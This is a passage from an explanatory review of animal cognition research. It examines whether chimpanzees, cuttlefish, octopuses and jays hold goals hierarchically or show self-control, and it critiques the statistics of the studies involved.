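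### How far apart can two actions be and still be connected?

Sanz and Morgan (2010) remarked in *Complexity of chimpanzee tool using behavior* that people often called chimpanzee tool use complex but had rarely analysed its structure systematically. Two research groups have since tried to do so using statistics rather than an observer's impressions. Both studied nut-cracking, in which a chimpanzee puts a nut on a stone or root and hits it with a hammer. They compared the real sequences of actions with those from a *Markov model*, in which each action depends only on the one before it. For example, if chimpanzees follow a strike with another strike 60% of the time, the model does too, regardless of what came before the first strike.

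Howard-Spink and colleagues used *mutual information*, which measures how much you learn about one element of a sequence by knowing another. They calculated it for pairs of actions a set number of places apart:

Mutual information = S(X) + S(Y) − S(X,Y)

S(X) is the uncertainty about the first action, S(Y) the uncertainty about the later one, and S(X,Y) the uncertainty about the pair. Suppose a chimpanzee strictly alternates between striking a nut and repositioning it. At a random point in the sequence, either action is equally likely, so each has one bit of uncertainty. Only two pairs of neighbouring actions occur, strike–reposition and reposition–strike, so the pair also has one bit. The mutual information, S(X) + S(Y) − S(X,Y), is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and you can predict one action from the other with certainty. If the chimpanzee chose at random every time, all four pairs would be equally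 common, so the pair would have two bits of uncertainty and the mutual information would be zero.

The further apart two actions are in a sequence, the less one usually helps predict the other. How quickly this information fades is a clue to how the sequence arose. In a Markov model, information passes from each action to the next, and the same fraction is lost with each extra step. This is called *exponential decay*. In a hierarchy, two distant actions can be connected through a larger unit that contains them both. If each level groups two units from the level below, doubling the distance adds only about one level, so the same fraction is lost with each doubling. This is called *power-law decay*. The table shows an invented example of each.

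| Distance between actions | Exponential decay (bits) | Power-law decay (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.00003 | 0.0625 |

A chimpanzee could also combine the two, chaining a few actions into short routines and arranging those routines hierarchically. The decay should then be exponential over short distances and follow a power law over longer ones. The distance at which the curve changes gives an estimate of the routines' length.

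#### Eight chimpanzees at Bossou

The recordings came from a clearing at Bossou in Guinea, where researchers leave stones and nuts for wild chimpanzees and film them from behind a screen. Howard-Spink and colleagues coded 8,261 actions by eight individuals, who cracked 303 nuts. Because repetition can also connect actions far apart in a sequence, they analysed the data a second time, counting each run of identical actions, such as five strikes in a row, as one action.

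| Chimpanzee | Age | Nuts cracked | Longest connection, all actions | Longest connection, repeats removed | Best-fitting decay, repeats removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanle | 14 | 85 | 17 | 16 | Combined |
| Tua | About 54 | 79 | 20 | 16 | Combined |
| Peley | 13 | 45 | 42 | 26 | Combined |
| Jeje | 14 | 39 | 22 | 11 | Unclear |
| Jire | About 53 | 22 | 11 | 9 | Unclear |
| Joya | 7 | 22 | 21 | 9 | Power law |
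| Foaf | 31 | 10 | 9 | 10 | Exponential |
| Flanle | 4 | 1 | 100 or more | 9 | Power law |

With all actions included, six of the eight chimpanzees had connections over longer distances than their Markov models produced. With repeats removed, only Fanle, Tua and Peley did. These three, half of the six adults, had also cracked the most nuts. The infant Flanle shows why the repeats had to be removed. He had the longest connections in the first analysis, but he spent much of his time playing with the stones and opened only one nut.

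The comparison with the Markov models was fairly lenient. Howard-Spink and colleagues simulated 100 sequences for each chimpanzee and checked whether the real animal exceeded a confidence interval around the simulated average. Individual simulated sequences vary more than their average, so some of them could exceed the interval too.

The decay curves also suggested hierarchy. With all actions included, a power law was part of the best-fitting curve for seven of the eight chimpanzees. The exception was Foaf, though he also had the fewest recorded actions. Five of the seven had the combined pattern, and the change from one kind of decay to the other implied routines of 2 to 8 actions. These chimpanzees averaged about 22 to 48 actions per nut, so the routines were much shorter than the full sequence.

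Howard-Spink and colleagues tested how often their method would find hierarchy where there was none. They generated hundreds of sequences from a Markov model of the whole group and fitted the same curves. A curve with a power law was the sole best fit 42% of the time, or 41% with repeats removed, so about three of the eight chimpanzees should appear hierarchical by chance. In the real data, seven did, or five with repeats removed, and the researchers concluded that these results were not false positives.

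That conclusion is reasonable for the first analysis but not for the second. If each chimpanzee had a 42% chance of a false positive, seven or more of the eight would get one only about 1% of the time. With repeats removed, five or more would do so about 18% of the time. This calculation is rough because it assumes the same error rate for every chimpanzee, but it still suggests that the decay curves provide weak evidence when repeats are removed.

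### Compressing a nut-cracking sequence

Taylor, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences*, looked for nested routines more directly. They used Sequitur, an algorithm that shortens a sequence by finding pairs that occur more than once and replacing each pair with a single symbol. It then looks for repeated pairs in the shortened sequence, which may include the new symbols. An invented example shows how one unit ends up inside another:

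1. The chimpanzee's actions are gather, strike, eat, gather, strike, eat, gather, strike, reposition.
2. "Gather, strike" occurs three times. Calling it A gives A, eat, A, eat, A, reposition.
3. "A, eat" now occurs twice. Calling it B gives B, B, A, reposition.

Nine actions have become four symbols. Each symbol represents a rule for rebuilding the original actions, and rule B contains rule A. Taylor and colleagues counted the rules in each sequence and measured how many actions each rule covered and how deeply the rules were nested. They also compared how single actions and smaller rules fit together inside each rule.

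One researcher followed 41 wild chimpanzees at Taï from January to April 2023 and recorded what they did from arriving at an anvil to leaving it. The team sorted the behaviour into seven kinds of action. They left out sequences of fewer than eight actions, which are too short to contain one rule inside another. That left 140 of the 284 sequences. For each one, they generated a random sequence and a Markov sequence of the same length.

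The rules in the real sequences covered longer stretches of behaviour and had more varied shapes than those in the Markov sequences. Taylor and colleagues found 29 rule shapes in the real sequences, 10 of which appeared in neither the Markov nor the random sequences. They describe the study as the first empirical demonstration of hierarchical structure in chimpanzee tool use.

However, the chimpanzees' rules were no more deeply nested than those from the Markov model, and there were no more of them per sequence. Even the 10 distinctive shapes were no deeper than the rest. Depth is the measure closest to the ordinary idea of a routine within a routine, so the claim of hierarchy depends on the length and variety of the rules. The Markov model reproduced about two-thirds of the shapes, but these accounted for a larger share of what the chimpanzees did, because the distinctive shapes were much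 rarer. The comparison also used only one set of 140 Markov sequences, and a few of the rare shapes might have turned up in a larger set.

Repetition is a problem here too, because this study did not remove it. If a chimpanzee hits a nut eight times, Sequitur replaces each pair of strikes with A, then each pair of As with B, reducing the sequence to B, B. It therefore finds one rule nested inside another when the chimpanzee has only repeated a single action. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that extra strikes may just mean that the nut was hard, the hammer was light or the first blow missed, and they recommend recording such details in future.

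#### Chimpanzees and stone toolmakers

Taylor and colleagues applied the same method to recordings of two modern experts making stone tools in ancient styles. The experts made nine tools in the older and simpler Oldowan style and eight in the later Acheulean style, which includes hand axes. The chimpanzee sequences contained fewer rules than the sequences for either style. Their rules were also shorter and less deeply nested than those for the Acheulean tools.

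This fits the idea that humans elaborated an ability they share with other apes, but the comparison is uneven. The human data came from only two expert toolmakers, who were shaping a tool, while the chimpanzees were using one. Sequitur has more chances to find repeats in a longer sequence, and the researchers did not match the human and chimpanzee sequences for length as they had with the simulated ones. The results for the two species also overlapped considerably, and the researchers note that the demands of each task may limit the structure they found.

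### A chain that learns to crack nuts

A simulation by Enquist and colleagues shows that an animal could learn nut-cracking without hierarchy. Their task has five steps: pick up a nut, put it on the anvil, pick up the hammer, strike, and eat. Inexperienced young chimpanzees at Bossou do about 40 different things with nuts and stones, such as kicking the stones or trying to eat a nut whole. That makes 40⁵, or about 100 million, possible sequences of five actions.

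The simulated chimpanzee succeeds in about 1,500 attempts, which is roughly four years at one attempt a day. Real chimpanzees become proficient at between three and a half and five years of age. The simulation learns this fast because it makes two realistic assumptions:

- On 1% of occasions, the young chimpanzee goes straight from the start to an open nut, as if it had stolen one from its mother. It learns to eat open nuts early on, so an open nut becomes rewarding in itself.
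- Three-quarters of mistakes do no harm. If the chimpanzee does something useless with a nut on the anvil, the nut usually stays there and the chimpanzee can try something else.

Value then spreads backwards from the open nut, as it did from the meat in the crow's chain. For hundreds of attempts, the simulated chimpanzee hardly ever finishes the sequence. It then becomes competent over about 100 attempts, once it has learned enough of the steps to complete the sequence often. An observer might well think it had suddenly understood the task.

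Black rats learn to eat pine seeds in a similar way. Enquist and colleagues describe experiments in which rats had to strip the scales from a pine cone to get at the seeds. Rats given only closed cones still hadn't learned after three months, but some succeeded when they started with partly opened cones. Only young rats raised by skilled mothers, from whom they stole seeds and half-opened cones, learned reliably. We would expect this if animals learn the steps nearest the food first, though it isn't direct evidence about chimpanzees.

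#### The reply from Taylor and colleagues

Taylor and colleagues accept that chaining may be enough for this simplified task but doubt that it can explain nut-cracking in the forest. The simulation has a single correct order, whereas a real chimpanzee may pick up either the nut or the hammer first, and may use a rock, a root or a branch high in a tree as its anvil. They argue that this variety probably requires planning and organisation beyond simple chaining. They think this is why the Markov model reproduced the common patterns but missed some of the more complex ones.

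Variety makes learning by chaining harder, because the animal would have to learn what to do in many more situations or generalise from one anvil to another. But the animal would also be more likely to find a correct order by accident if there were several, so it isn't obvious that variety favours planning overall.

The Markov model also differs from the kind of chaining that Enquist and colleagues propose. The model predicts each action from the previous action, whereas a chaining chimpanzee chooses each action according to what it sees, which can preserve the effects of much earlier actions. Suppose that one anvil is unsteady. A chimpanzee using it will keep stopping to reposition the nut, so early repositioning predicts more repositioning dozens of actions later. A Markov model of the actions would miss this connection, although the chimpanzee is only reacting to a nut that has moved.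 Howard-Spink and colleagues make the related point that a nut lying on the anvil can remind a chimpanzee of what it has already done.

Outperforming a Markov model of actions therefore doesn't rule out chaining. A fairer comparison would give the simulated chimpanzee nuts of different hardness and a variety of anvils, let it learn by chaining, and analyse its actions with both methods. Neither group did this. If the simulated sequences had the same long connections and distinctive rules as the real ones, the statistics would give no reason to prefer hierarchy over chaining.

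### Nested actions and the goal they serve

Even if a better test confirmed that chimpanzees build long sequences out of short routines, it would not follow that they were planning, as with the crow's two routines. Howard-Spink and colleagues mention that the combined decay pattern, their main sign of hierarchy in chimpanzees, also fits the grooming of fruit flies and the swimming of zebrafish. Few people would conclude that a fly cleaning its wings has a plan with subgoals. More likely, many nervous systems produce long stretches of behaviour by combining short ones.

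Taylor and colleagues say that practised routines or the mechanics of the body could also create hierarchical patterns. Howard-Spink and colleagues can't tell which 2 to 8 actions make up each routine, or whether a chimpanzee understands that one goal serves another. It might pause one routine to correct a problem and then resume it.

The tools that chimpanzees carry are better evidence about their goals than the order of their actions, because chimpanzees can choose a tool for a place and a task that are still out of sight. Termite nests could provide a more direct test of whether fetching a tool serves a further goal, since only some underground nests already have a puncturing stick beside them. Musgrave and colleagues suggest recording how many sticks are at a nest and how long ago each chimpanzee last visited. If chimpanzees bring a stick mainly to nests where they found none last time,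 they are probably fetching it because they need a way in. If they bring one just as often to nests that already have several, the stick may have become worth carrying for its own sake.

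## What can octopuses and cuttlefish do with a distant goal?

Jays, crows and apes are all vertebrates, so they may have inherited some of their abilities from a common ancestor. Octopuses and cuttlefish, which are molluscs called *cephalopods*, provide a more independent comparison. Billard, Schnell and colleagues (2020), in *Cuttlefish show flexible and future-dependent foraging cognition*, put the split between cephalopods and vertebrates at about 550 million years ago. If an octopus can keep a subgoal subordinate to a final goal, that ability probably evolved more than once.

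An octopus has about 500 million neurons, compared with about one million in a bee (*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*). Its brain contains about 140 million (Richter, Hochner and Kuba, 2016, *Pull or Push?*), which leaves more than two-thirds outside the brain, mostly in the arms. An arm sometimes processes what it touches and tastes without involving the brain (Schnell, Farndale Wright and Clayton, 2023, *The Inner Lives of Cephalopods*). In other tasks, the brain combines information from the arms with what the octopus sees. An octopus might therefore set out to get a crab and leave an arm to work out some of the movements. This would divide the work between parts of the body, but it wouldn't mean that the octopus treats one outcome as a means to another.

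Cephalopods also live differently from crows and apes. Most are solitary, and *Octopus Brains Defy a Long-Held Rule About Why Animals Evolve Intelligence* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that their brain size is related to their habitat, not their social life. They also die young. The common cuttlefish lives less than two years on average, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks*. The simulated chimpanzee that learned nut-cracking by chaining needed about four years at one attempt a day, which is longer than the average cuttlefish lives.

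### Leaving a crab when shrimp is coming

Billard and colleagues tested 29 young cuttlefish, 19 in France and 10 in the United States, all of which preferred shrimp to crab. In their first experiment, each cuttlefish found one crab in its tank every morning. Some also got a shrimp every evening, while others got one only on random evenings. After 16 days the researchers swapped the two schedules.

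The cuttlefish ate fewer crabs when shrimp came every evening, and changed their habits after the swap. The paper gives an effect size of 22.4 for the difference between schedules, which means crab-eating varied about 22 times as much between schedules as within them. This ratio measures how clear the difference was, not how many fewer crabs the cuttlefish ate. Hunger could also explain the difference, because the cuttlefish on the random schedule got fewer shrimp overall.

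The second experiment controlled for hunger by providing shrimp every other evening. The cuttlefish ate fewer crabs on days when shrimp was due, with effect sizes of 10.4 in France and 11.7 in the United States. If hunger had driven their eating, they would have eaten more crabs on those days, because they had gone without shrimp the evening before.

The French cuttlefish took 23 days on average, and the American ones 31, to behave correctly on eight days out of ten, which meant leaving the crabs when shrimp was due and eating them when it wasn't. The researchers tested each animal until it reached this mark, and an animal choosing at random would reach it in about 5% of ten-day runs. The difference in the cuttlefish's behavior between the two kinds of day is therefore better evidence than the fact that they passed.

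#### Is a learned expectation enough?

A cuttlefish could learn this pattern without planning. Suppose crabs are worth 2 to it, and shrimp is worth 5 if it is hungry but 2 if it has eaten crabs that day. When shrimp is due, eating the crabs brings 2 + 2 = 4 by nightfall, and leaving them brings 5. On other days, eating them brings 2 and leaving them brings nothing. If the cuttlefish remembers whether it had shrimp last night and repeats whatever has worked best after such a night, it will end up leaving the crabs only when shrimp is due. It can do this without thinking about the coming evening, as long as it connects the evening's enjoyment with a choice it made hours earlier, as jays do in the mnemonic association hypothesis.

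Cuttlefish probably have the memory needed to pursue a distant goal. In *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, they learned that a less preferred food returned to its place after one hour and a preferred food after three. Octopuses seem to remember the order of events instead of how long ago each one happened, according to a review by Schnell and colleagues.

Billard and colleagues suggest another explanation, *anticipatory contrast*, in which an animal eats less of an ordinary food because it has learned that a better one will follow. The cuttlefish would still expect shrimp, but that expectation may make the crab less appealing without the cuttlefish deliberately saving its appetite.

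So a learned expectation is enough to explain the results. The shrimp also arrived whether or not the cuttlefish had eaten the crabs, so leaving a crab was not a step towards getting shrimp. Billard and colleagues don't claim to have shown planning, and they say researchers must still test whether cuttlefish can act independently of what they want at the time. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis raised the same problem for jays.

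### Waiting for a better meal

The evidence for persistence is stronger. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021) let cuttlefish choose between eating a piece of king prawn at once and waiting for a live grass shrimp, which they preferred. Each food was in its own clear chamber, and symbols on the doors indicated when each one would open. If a cuttlefish approached one food, the researchers removed the other.

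The delay started at 10 seconds and increased in 10-second steps. All six cuttlefish waited for the shrimp, and the longest delays they tolerated ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Two others refused to take part. While waiting, the cuttlefish turned away from the prawn, perhaps to distract themselves. When the delay became too long, they ate the prawn.

In a control condition, the cuttlefish could see the shrimp, but its door never opened. Hakai Magazine explains that this checked whether the researchers had merely trained the animals to wait in any situation. The cuttlefish took the prawn, so they had not lost interest in it or learned to wait whenever they saw a shrimp.

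The cuttlefish waited only when waiting would get them the shrimp, so in this respect waiting looks like a means to that goal. However, they had learned what the symbols meant and might have learned a separate response to each one. Reward can turn waiting into a habit, as it did in the simulation by Enquist and colleagues. A more informative test would change the symbol while a cuttlefish was already waiting, from the one for a delayed door to the one for a door that never opens. If the cuttlefish was waiting for the shrimp, it should then go to the prawn immediately.

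The cuttlefish that waited longer also did better on a learning test, but their patience may be a specialised skill. The researchers suggest this patience is a by-product of camouflage, since cuttlefish spend long periods motionless on the sea bed between short hunting trips. An animal could be very good at staying still for a meal but bad at keeping a goal through several different actions.

Very few other studies address this question in cuttlefish. *To know or not to know?*, a 2024 review, cites only these two studies when it describes cuttlefish decisions as future-oriented.

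### Carrying a shelter and finding the way home

The longest sequence reported in a cephalopod comes from the wild. In 2009, Finn and colleagues described octopuses that carried coconut shells and later hid in them. Mather (2022), in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, recounts how the octopuses gathered split shells, cleaned out the sand and held the halves under the web between their arms as they crossed soft ground. An octopus got no shelter from the shells until it stopped, put the halves back together and crawled inside.

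Mather considers this undoubtedly predictive. She argues that an octopus must be able to imagine the buried halves as a finished shelter and foresee needing one where it is going. But she acknowledges that the 2009 report contained no quantitative results and that nobody has followed it up.

Her own account of why the behaviour is useful suggests a simpler explanation. Octopuses have soft bodies and many predators, and solid hiding places are scarce on sand and mud. Natural selection could have favoured octopuses that liked portable shelters, just as it could have favoured jays that liked hiding food. An octopus that liked shells would carry them without picturing the next predator. This liking can't be specific to coconuts, because octopuses also shelter in beer bottles, tyres and plastic waste.

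A field experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could put plenty of ready-made dens in an area that an octopus visits regularly and see whether it still took its shells there. An octopus that carries shells because it will need shelter should stop once it knows about the dens, while one that simply likes having them should keep bringing them.

Octopuses can keep heading for a place they cannot see. Mather describes a study in Bermuda in which observers followed octopuses on hunting trips, many of which took the animals well out of sight of their dens. On 11 occasions, something displaced an octopus from its path. In one case the octopus found its outward path and retraced it, and in the other ten it went directly home from a new direction.

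A fixed sequence of learned turns would not have worked from an unfamiliar starting point, so these octopuses must have been guided by the den's location. A landmark near the den could have been enough, since octopuses in a laboratory learned to head for a landmark even after it was moved. The octopuses' return to their dens is good evidence that an octopus can persist with a destination when circumstances change, but it isn't evidence of subordination, because there was no intermediate outcome the octopus might have come to want for its own sake.

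### Jars, puzzle boxes and a mirror

Laboratory tasks for octopuses usually involve opening a container with food inside. In the table, a dependent step is anything the octopus must do before it can take the food.

| Task | What the octopus has to do | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plugged jar | Remove a rubber plug | 1 |
| Screw-top jar or capped tube | Unscrew the lid | 1 |
| L-shaped container behind a partition | Work the container through a hole, then open it | 2 |
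| Mirror | Go to the place that matches the reflection | 1 |

The plugged jar comes from a 1990 experiment by Fiorito and colleagues. The task never changed, and Richter and colleagues point out that nobody could tell whether the octopuses had solved it by trial and error or learned a fixed response to the jar. *Sensorial Hierarchy in Octopus vulgaris's Food Choice* used screw-top jars to test whether octopuses relied more on sight or smell. In one condition they could neither see nor smell the food, but the jar still contained some, so the experiment could not show whether an octopus would open a jar it knew was empty.

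Richter and colleagues made their task harder in stages. Seven octopuses first learned to open an L-shaped container with shrimp inside. The researchers then placed the container on the far side of a partition, with one leg of the L sticking through a tight hole. The hole kept the container shut, so the octopus had to get it through before opening it. An octopus's instinct is to grab and pull, but here it also had to let go and lever the container round its corner.

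All seven learned to do this, though one needed 24 days. The researchers then replaced the clear partition with an opaque one, turned the container upside down, and finally placed it at random in one of four orientations. Five octopuses passed on the first day with the container upside down, and six passed on the first day of random orientations. Overall, the octopuses succeeded in 1,229 of 1,469 trials.

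It is unclear how much of this was trial and error. Richter and colleagues argue that the octopuses didn't rely on it throughout, because individuals reacted differently to each change. But they think the octopuses very likely used it once the orientation became unpredictable. At that stage the octopuses did about equally well with all four orientations, including the two they had never practised, as we would expect if they just kept levering the container in different directions until it moved.

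A later puzzle-box study fits this explanation. *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance* (Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues, 2023) found that octopuses more inclined to approach new objects were more likely to open the box, but did not open it sooner. Success may depend partly on how willing an octopus is to keep handling the box.

The L-shaped container experiment is weak evidence of nesting. The octopuses could change how they got the container through the hole without relearning how to open it, as we would expect if each were a separate routine. Chaining predicts the same thing, since a stuck container would trigger levering and a free one would trigger opening. The researchers also counted a trial as a success once the corner was through, so their success rates don't measure the opening step. Nobody seems to have analysed octopus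 actions with the statistical methods used on chimpanzee nut-cracking.

More recent experiments have not added further steps. In *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides*, from 2025, three of nine octopuses learned to unscrew the cap of a test tube to get shrimp. All three later played with the loose cap, but none of the nine played with the tube. Conditioned reinforcement doesn't explain this preference very well, because the tube had held the shrimp and should have become attractive too. An octopus can evidently be interested in part of a feeding apparatus when it isn't using that part to get food.

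Dartmouth's *Study Shows Octopuses’ Impressive Ability to Navigate Space* (2026) reports on three octopuses that saw a virtual crab in a mirror. The researchers projected the crab behind the octopus, on the left or the right, and gave the octopus a live crab if it turned round and went to the correct side. The octopuses chose correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were pursuing something they could not see directly, but they may only have learned in training which way to go for each position of the reflection.

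### A test of subordination for octopuses

No published experiment appears to have tested nesting or subordination in cephalopods in the way that the metatool trials tested crows. An octopus has never had to choose which inedible object to fetch according to the food it would later release. An experiment could use skills that octopuses already have:

1. The octopus learns to get a smooth ball from a white jar and use it to release a crab from a box.
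2. It learns to get a grooved ball from a black jar and use it to release a shrimp from another box.
3. It practises both equally, until it opens either jar equally often when both foods are available.

The balls differ in texture because, as Richter and colleagues mention, octopuses can tell surfaces apart by touch, but not shapes. The boxes are sealed so that no smell escapes, and they stand behind a partition. In each test, the octopus looks at both boxes, then goes to the jars, where it can no longer see the food. It can open only one jar.

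| Change before or during the test | An octopus that is chaining | An octopus that keeps the ball subordinate to the food |
|---|---|---|
| One box is empty | Opens either jar | Opens the jar for the full box |
| The shrimp has become bitter | Opens either jar | Opens the jar that leads to the crab |
| The octopus already has the smooth ball, and only the crab is available | Opens a jar anyway | Takes the ball straight to the crab's box |
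| The food disappears while the octopus is carrying the ball | Takes the ball to the box anyway | Abandons the ball |

A single jar would make the results harder to interpret, because animals sometimes solve puzzles for no obvious reward. Lloyd (2026), in *This adorable footage shows how some animals solve puzzles purely for fun*, describes raccoons that kept opening latches after they had eaten the marshmallow inside a box. An octopus that opened the jar when there was no food might also be exploring. With two jars, neither curiosity nor a general liking for balls should lead it to favour one over the other.

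When one box is empty, the octopus could go to the white jar because it remembers the crab, without any thought of using the ball, as in the experiment with crows and three tools. Making the shrimp bitter avoids this, since both boxes look as they did in training. Billard and colleagues mention that cuttlefish change their preferences when researchers coat their favourite prey with bitter quinine, but someone would have to check that this works with octopuses. The octopus should also taste the bitter shrimp before the test, away from the boxes, because Balleine's rats had to rediscover that they disliked the sugar before they cut back on the earlier action, and an octopus might need to as well.

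The most informative result would be each octopus's first choice after the shrimp becomes bitter, before it can learn from the outcome. With seven octopuses, as in Richter's study, all seven would choose correctly by luck once in 128 experiments, and six or more would once in 16, which is too often to be convincing. With ten octopuses, nine or more would choose correctly by luck about 1% of the time.

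Removing the food halfway would add a test that the crow and ape studies also left out, but an octopus's arms would complicate the result. Octopuses seldom let go of an object once they have grabbed it, and an arm can process some information without the brain, so an octopus might keep hold of the ball after it had stopped trying to get the crab. Researchers should therefore record whether it still takes the ball to the box, not how long it holds on.

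## Do more competent animals hold goals better?

The cuttlefish that waited longest for a live shrimp were also the better learners, and researchers have found similar patterns in chimpanzees and jays. The claim that cleverer animals hold goals better could mean that individuals within a species differ in this way, so that the jay that learns fastest also waits longest. It could also mean that clever species hold goals better than less clever ones, which may be true even if individuals within a species show no such pattern. In either case, cleverness and goal-holding may go together without one causing the other, since both could depend on something else, such as good health or a calm temperament.

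*Competence* here means how well an animal performs across varied tasks, measured separately from how steadily it holds a goal. Most studies measure goal-holding by *delay of gratification*, a kind of persistence in which the animal gives up a lesser reward now to get a better one later. Delay of gratification is also a common measure of self-control.

### Individuals that wait longer

Beran and Hopkins (2018), in *Self-Control in Chimpanzees Relates to General Intelligence*, gave 40 chimpanzees the *hybrid delay task*, in which an animal chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later. If it chooses the larger one, the experimenter adds food at a steady rate until the animal starts to eat, so a chimpanzee can choose to wait and then start eating before all the food has been added.

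The chimpanzees also had a general intelligence score based on 13 other tasks. This score was more strongly related to how efficiently they waited after choosing to wait than to how often they made that choice. Choosing a delayed reward and sticking with the choice may therefore be separate skills, and the more intelligent chimpanzees were mainly better at sticking with it.

*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) with better task-based delay of gratification skills* (Hopkins, Cox and colleagues, 2024), a later study of 88 chimpanzees, found that those that waited more efficiently were rated higher for intelligence and extraversion and lower for impulsiveness. Ratings are weaker evidence than tests, because an observer may mistake a patient chimpanzee for a clever one. Hopkins and Beran worked on both studies, so the later one isn't independent confirmation. Its results for age are harder to explain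 by a simple link with intelligence, because the oldest males waited more efficiently than younger adult males, while efficiency declined with age in females.

Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022), in *Waiting for a better possibility*, gave ten Eurasian jays a version of the cuttlefish task. A jay could eat bread or cheese from an open drawer right away, or wait 5 to 320 seconds for a mealworm in a closed one. The jays also took five other tests of memory for places, keeping track of hidden objects, and three kinds of learning. The jays that did better on these tests waited longer.

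#### How much can nine jays show?

Schnell and colleagues measured the relation with *Kendall's tau*, which compares the order of every pair of birds on two rankings. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order on both, 0 if half of them are, and −1 if none are. Tau was 0.956 when the jays had to resist their second-favourite food, and 0.722, with nine birds, when they had to resist their third-favourite.

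Nine birds make 36 pairs. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.722 means that 31 pairs came in the same order on both rankings and 5 did not, since (31 − 5) ÷ 36 = 0.722. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval:

1. Convert tau to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetrical: ½ × ln((1 + 0.722) ÷ (1 − 0.722)) = 0.91.
2. Find the standard error on that scale: √(0.437 ÷ (9 − 4)) = 0.30.
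3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives a range from 0.33 to 1.49.
4. Convert the ends of the range back to tau: 0.32 to 0.90.

If you picked two jays at random, the one with the better test scores would also wait longer 66% of the time at the lower end of the interval and 95% of the time at the upper end. So the relation could be anywhere from modest to almost perfect. The same approximation would give a narrower interval for the other result, but it is unreliable for a tau as high as 0.956.

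We can learn even less from six cuttlefish. They form 15 pairs, and by this measure a correlation reaches the usual 5% threshold only if at most one pair is out of order. A study that small can detect only a nearly perfect correlation, so any correlation it detects is probably stronger than the true one.

#### What else the scores could reflect

The jays' scores on the five tests were consistent. A single statistical factor accounted for 93.4% of the variation, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between tests. Schnell and colleagues interpret this factor as general intelligence. But correlations this high are surprising, because they deliberately kept the number of trials low, and chance errors in short tests should weaken the correlations between them. Perhaps some birds were more comfortable being tested, which would improve their scores on everything, including waiting.

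How long an animal waits also depends on how much it wants the food in front of it. The jays' average maximum wait was 72 seconds with their second-favourite food on offer and 76 seconds with their third-favourite, which was not a significant difference. However, one bird, Jaylo, waited 320 seconds with the second-favourite food and dropped out of the other condition. Without her, the 72-second average falls to about 44 seconds, so the other nine birds apparently waited much longer when the alternative was less tempting. Jaylo dropped out because she had stopped eating bread even when she couldn't get the mealworm. Her long wait may reflect exceptional self-control or little interest in the lesser foods.

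### Does waiting make an animal clever, or the reverse?

Schnell and colleagues consider whether the more intelligent jays simply learned the rules of the waiting task faster. They reply that four of their five tests did not directly measure the ability to hold back a response, but that answers a different objection, that the tests and the waiting task both measured self-control. Three of the five tests measured learning, and the waiting task also required the jays to learn what the symbols on the drawers meant, so fast learners could have had an advantage without more self-control.

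The cuttlefish result has the same weakness. According to *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, the animals first learned that one of two stimuli led to food, and then that the other one did. To do well at this *reversal learning*, a cuttlefish must both learn quickly and stop choosing the stimulus that used to lead to food. Either skill could have helped the cuttlefish wait.

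Experiments with humans suggest that competence can help with waiting. Schnell and colleagues describe research in which people who had to hold other information in mind became more likely to choose a smaller, immediate reward. In another study, people showed more self-control when they had to give reasons for their choices. Being able to wait could also plausibly improve scores on tests of competence, since an animal that grabs the first cup it sees will do badly on a memory test even if its memory is good.

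The human evidence also shows how a third factor can produce a correlation. In the marshmallow test, children who waited longer for a second treat later did better socially and academically. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) reports that a study with a more representative American sample found no correlation between waiting and teenage behaviour after accounting for family background and parents' education. It also cites evidence that children wait less in unreliable surroundings, which is sensible because a promised reward may never arrive. An animal that has often lost food to rivals might likewise take the immediate reward, however clever it is.

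None of the studies of chimpanzees, jays or cuttlefish changed one ability and measured the effect on the other, so we can't tell from them which of these explanations is right.

### Thirty-six species and a transparent tube

The largest comparison between species is a 2014 study in which MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. Michael Beran summarises it in *The comparative science of “self-control”* (2015).

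In the *cylinder task*, an animal learns to take food out of an opaque tube by reaching in at one end. The experimenters then swap the tube for a transparent one. Reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall counts as an error. In the *A-not-B task*, an animal gets used to finding food in one place, then watches the experimenter move it to another. Searching in the old place counts as an error.

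Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and social group size was a poor one. The great apes did best. But the study included 23 primate species and only seven bird species. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) point out that the relation with brain size held only for the cylinder task. They tested five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws on it. The table compares the three species with some of MacLean's.

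| Species | Correct responses | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 |
| Grey wolf | 77% | 127 |
| Western scrub-jay | 77% | 2.9 |

Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, though their brains are about one twenty-fifth the size. Brain volume predicted success among the birds, but it does not work as a general scale for birds and mammals together.

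Results from parrots weaken the case for neuron number as an alternative measure, which had seemed promising because birds pack neurons more densely than mammals do. Parrots' brains are at least as large as those of ravens and crows and about as densely packed, so Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) expected them to match the corvids on the cylinder task. In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, 38 parrots of four species responded correctly on 45% of trials, compared with an average of 96% for the three corvid species. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* describes good self-control on the same task in a small songbird.

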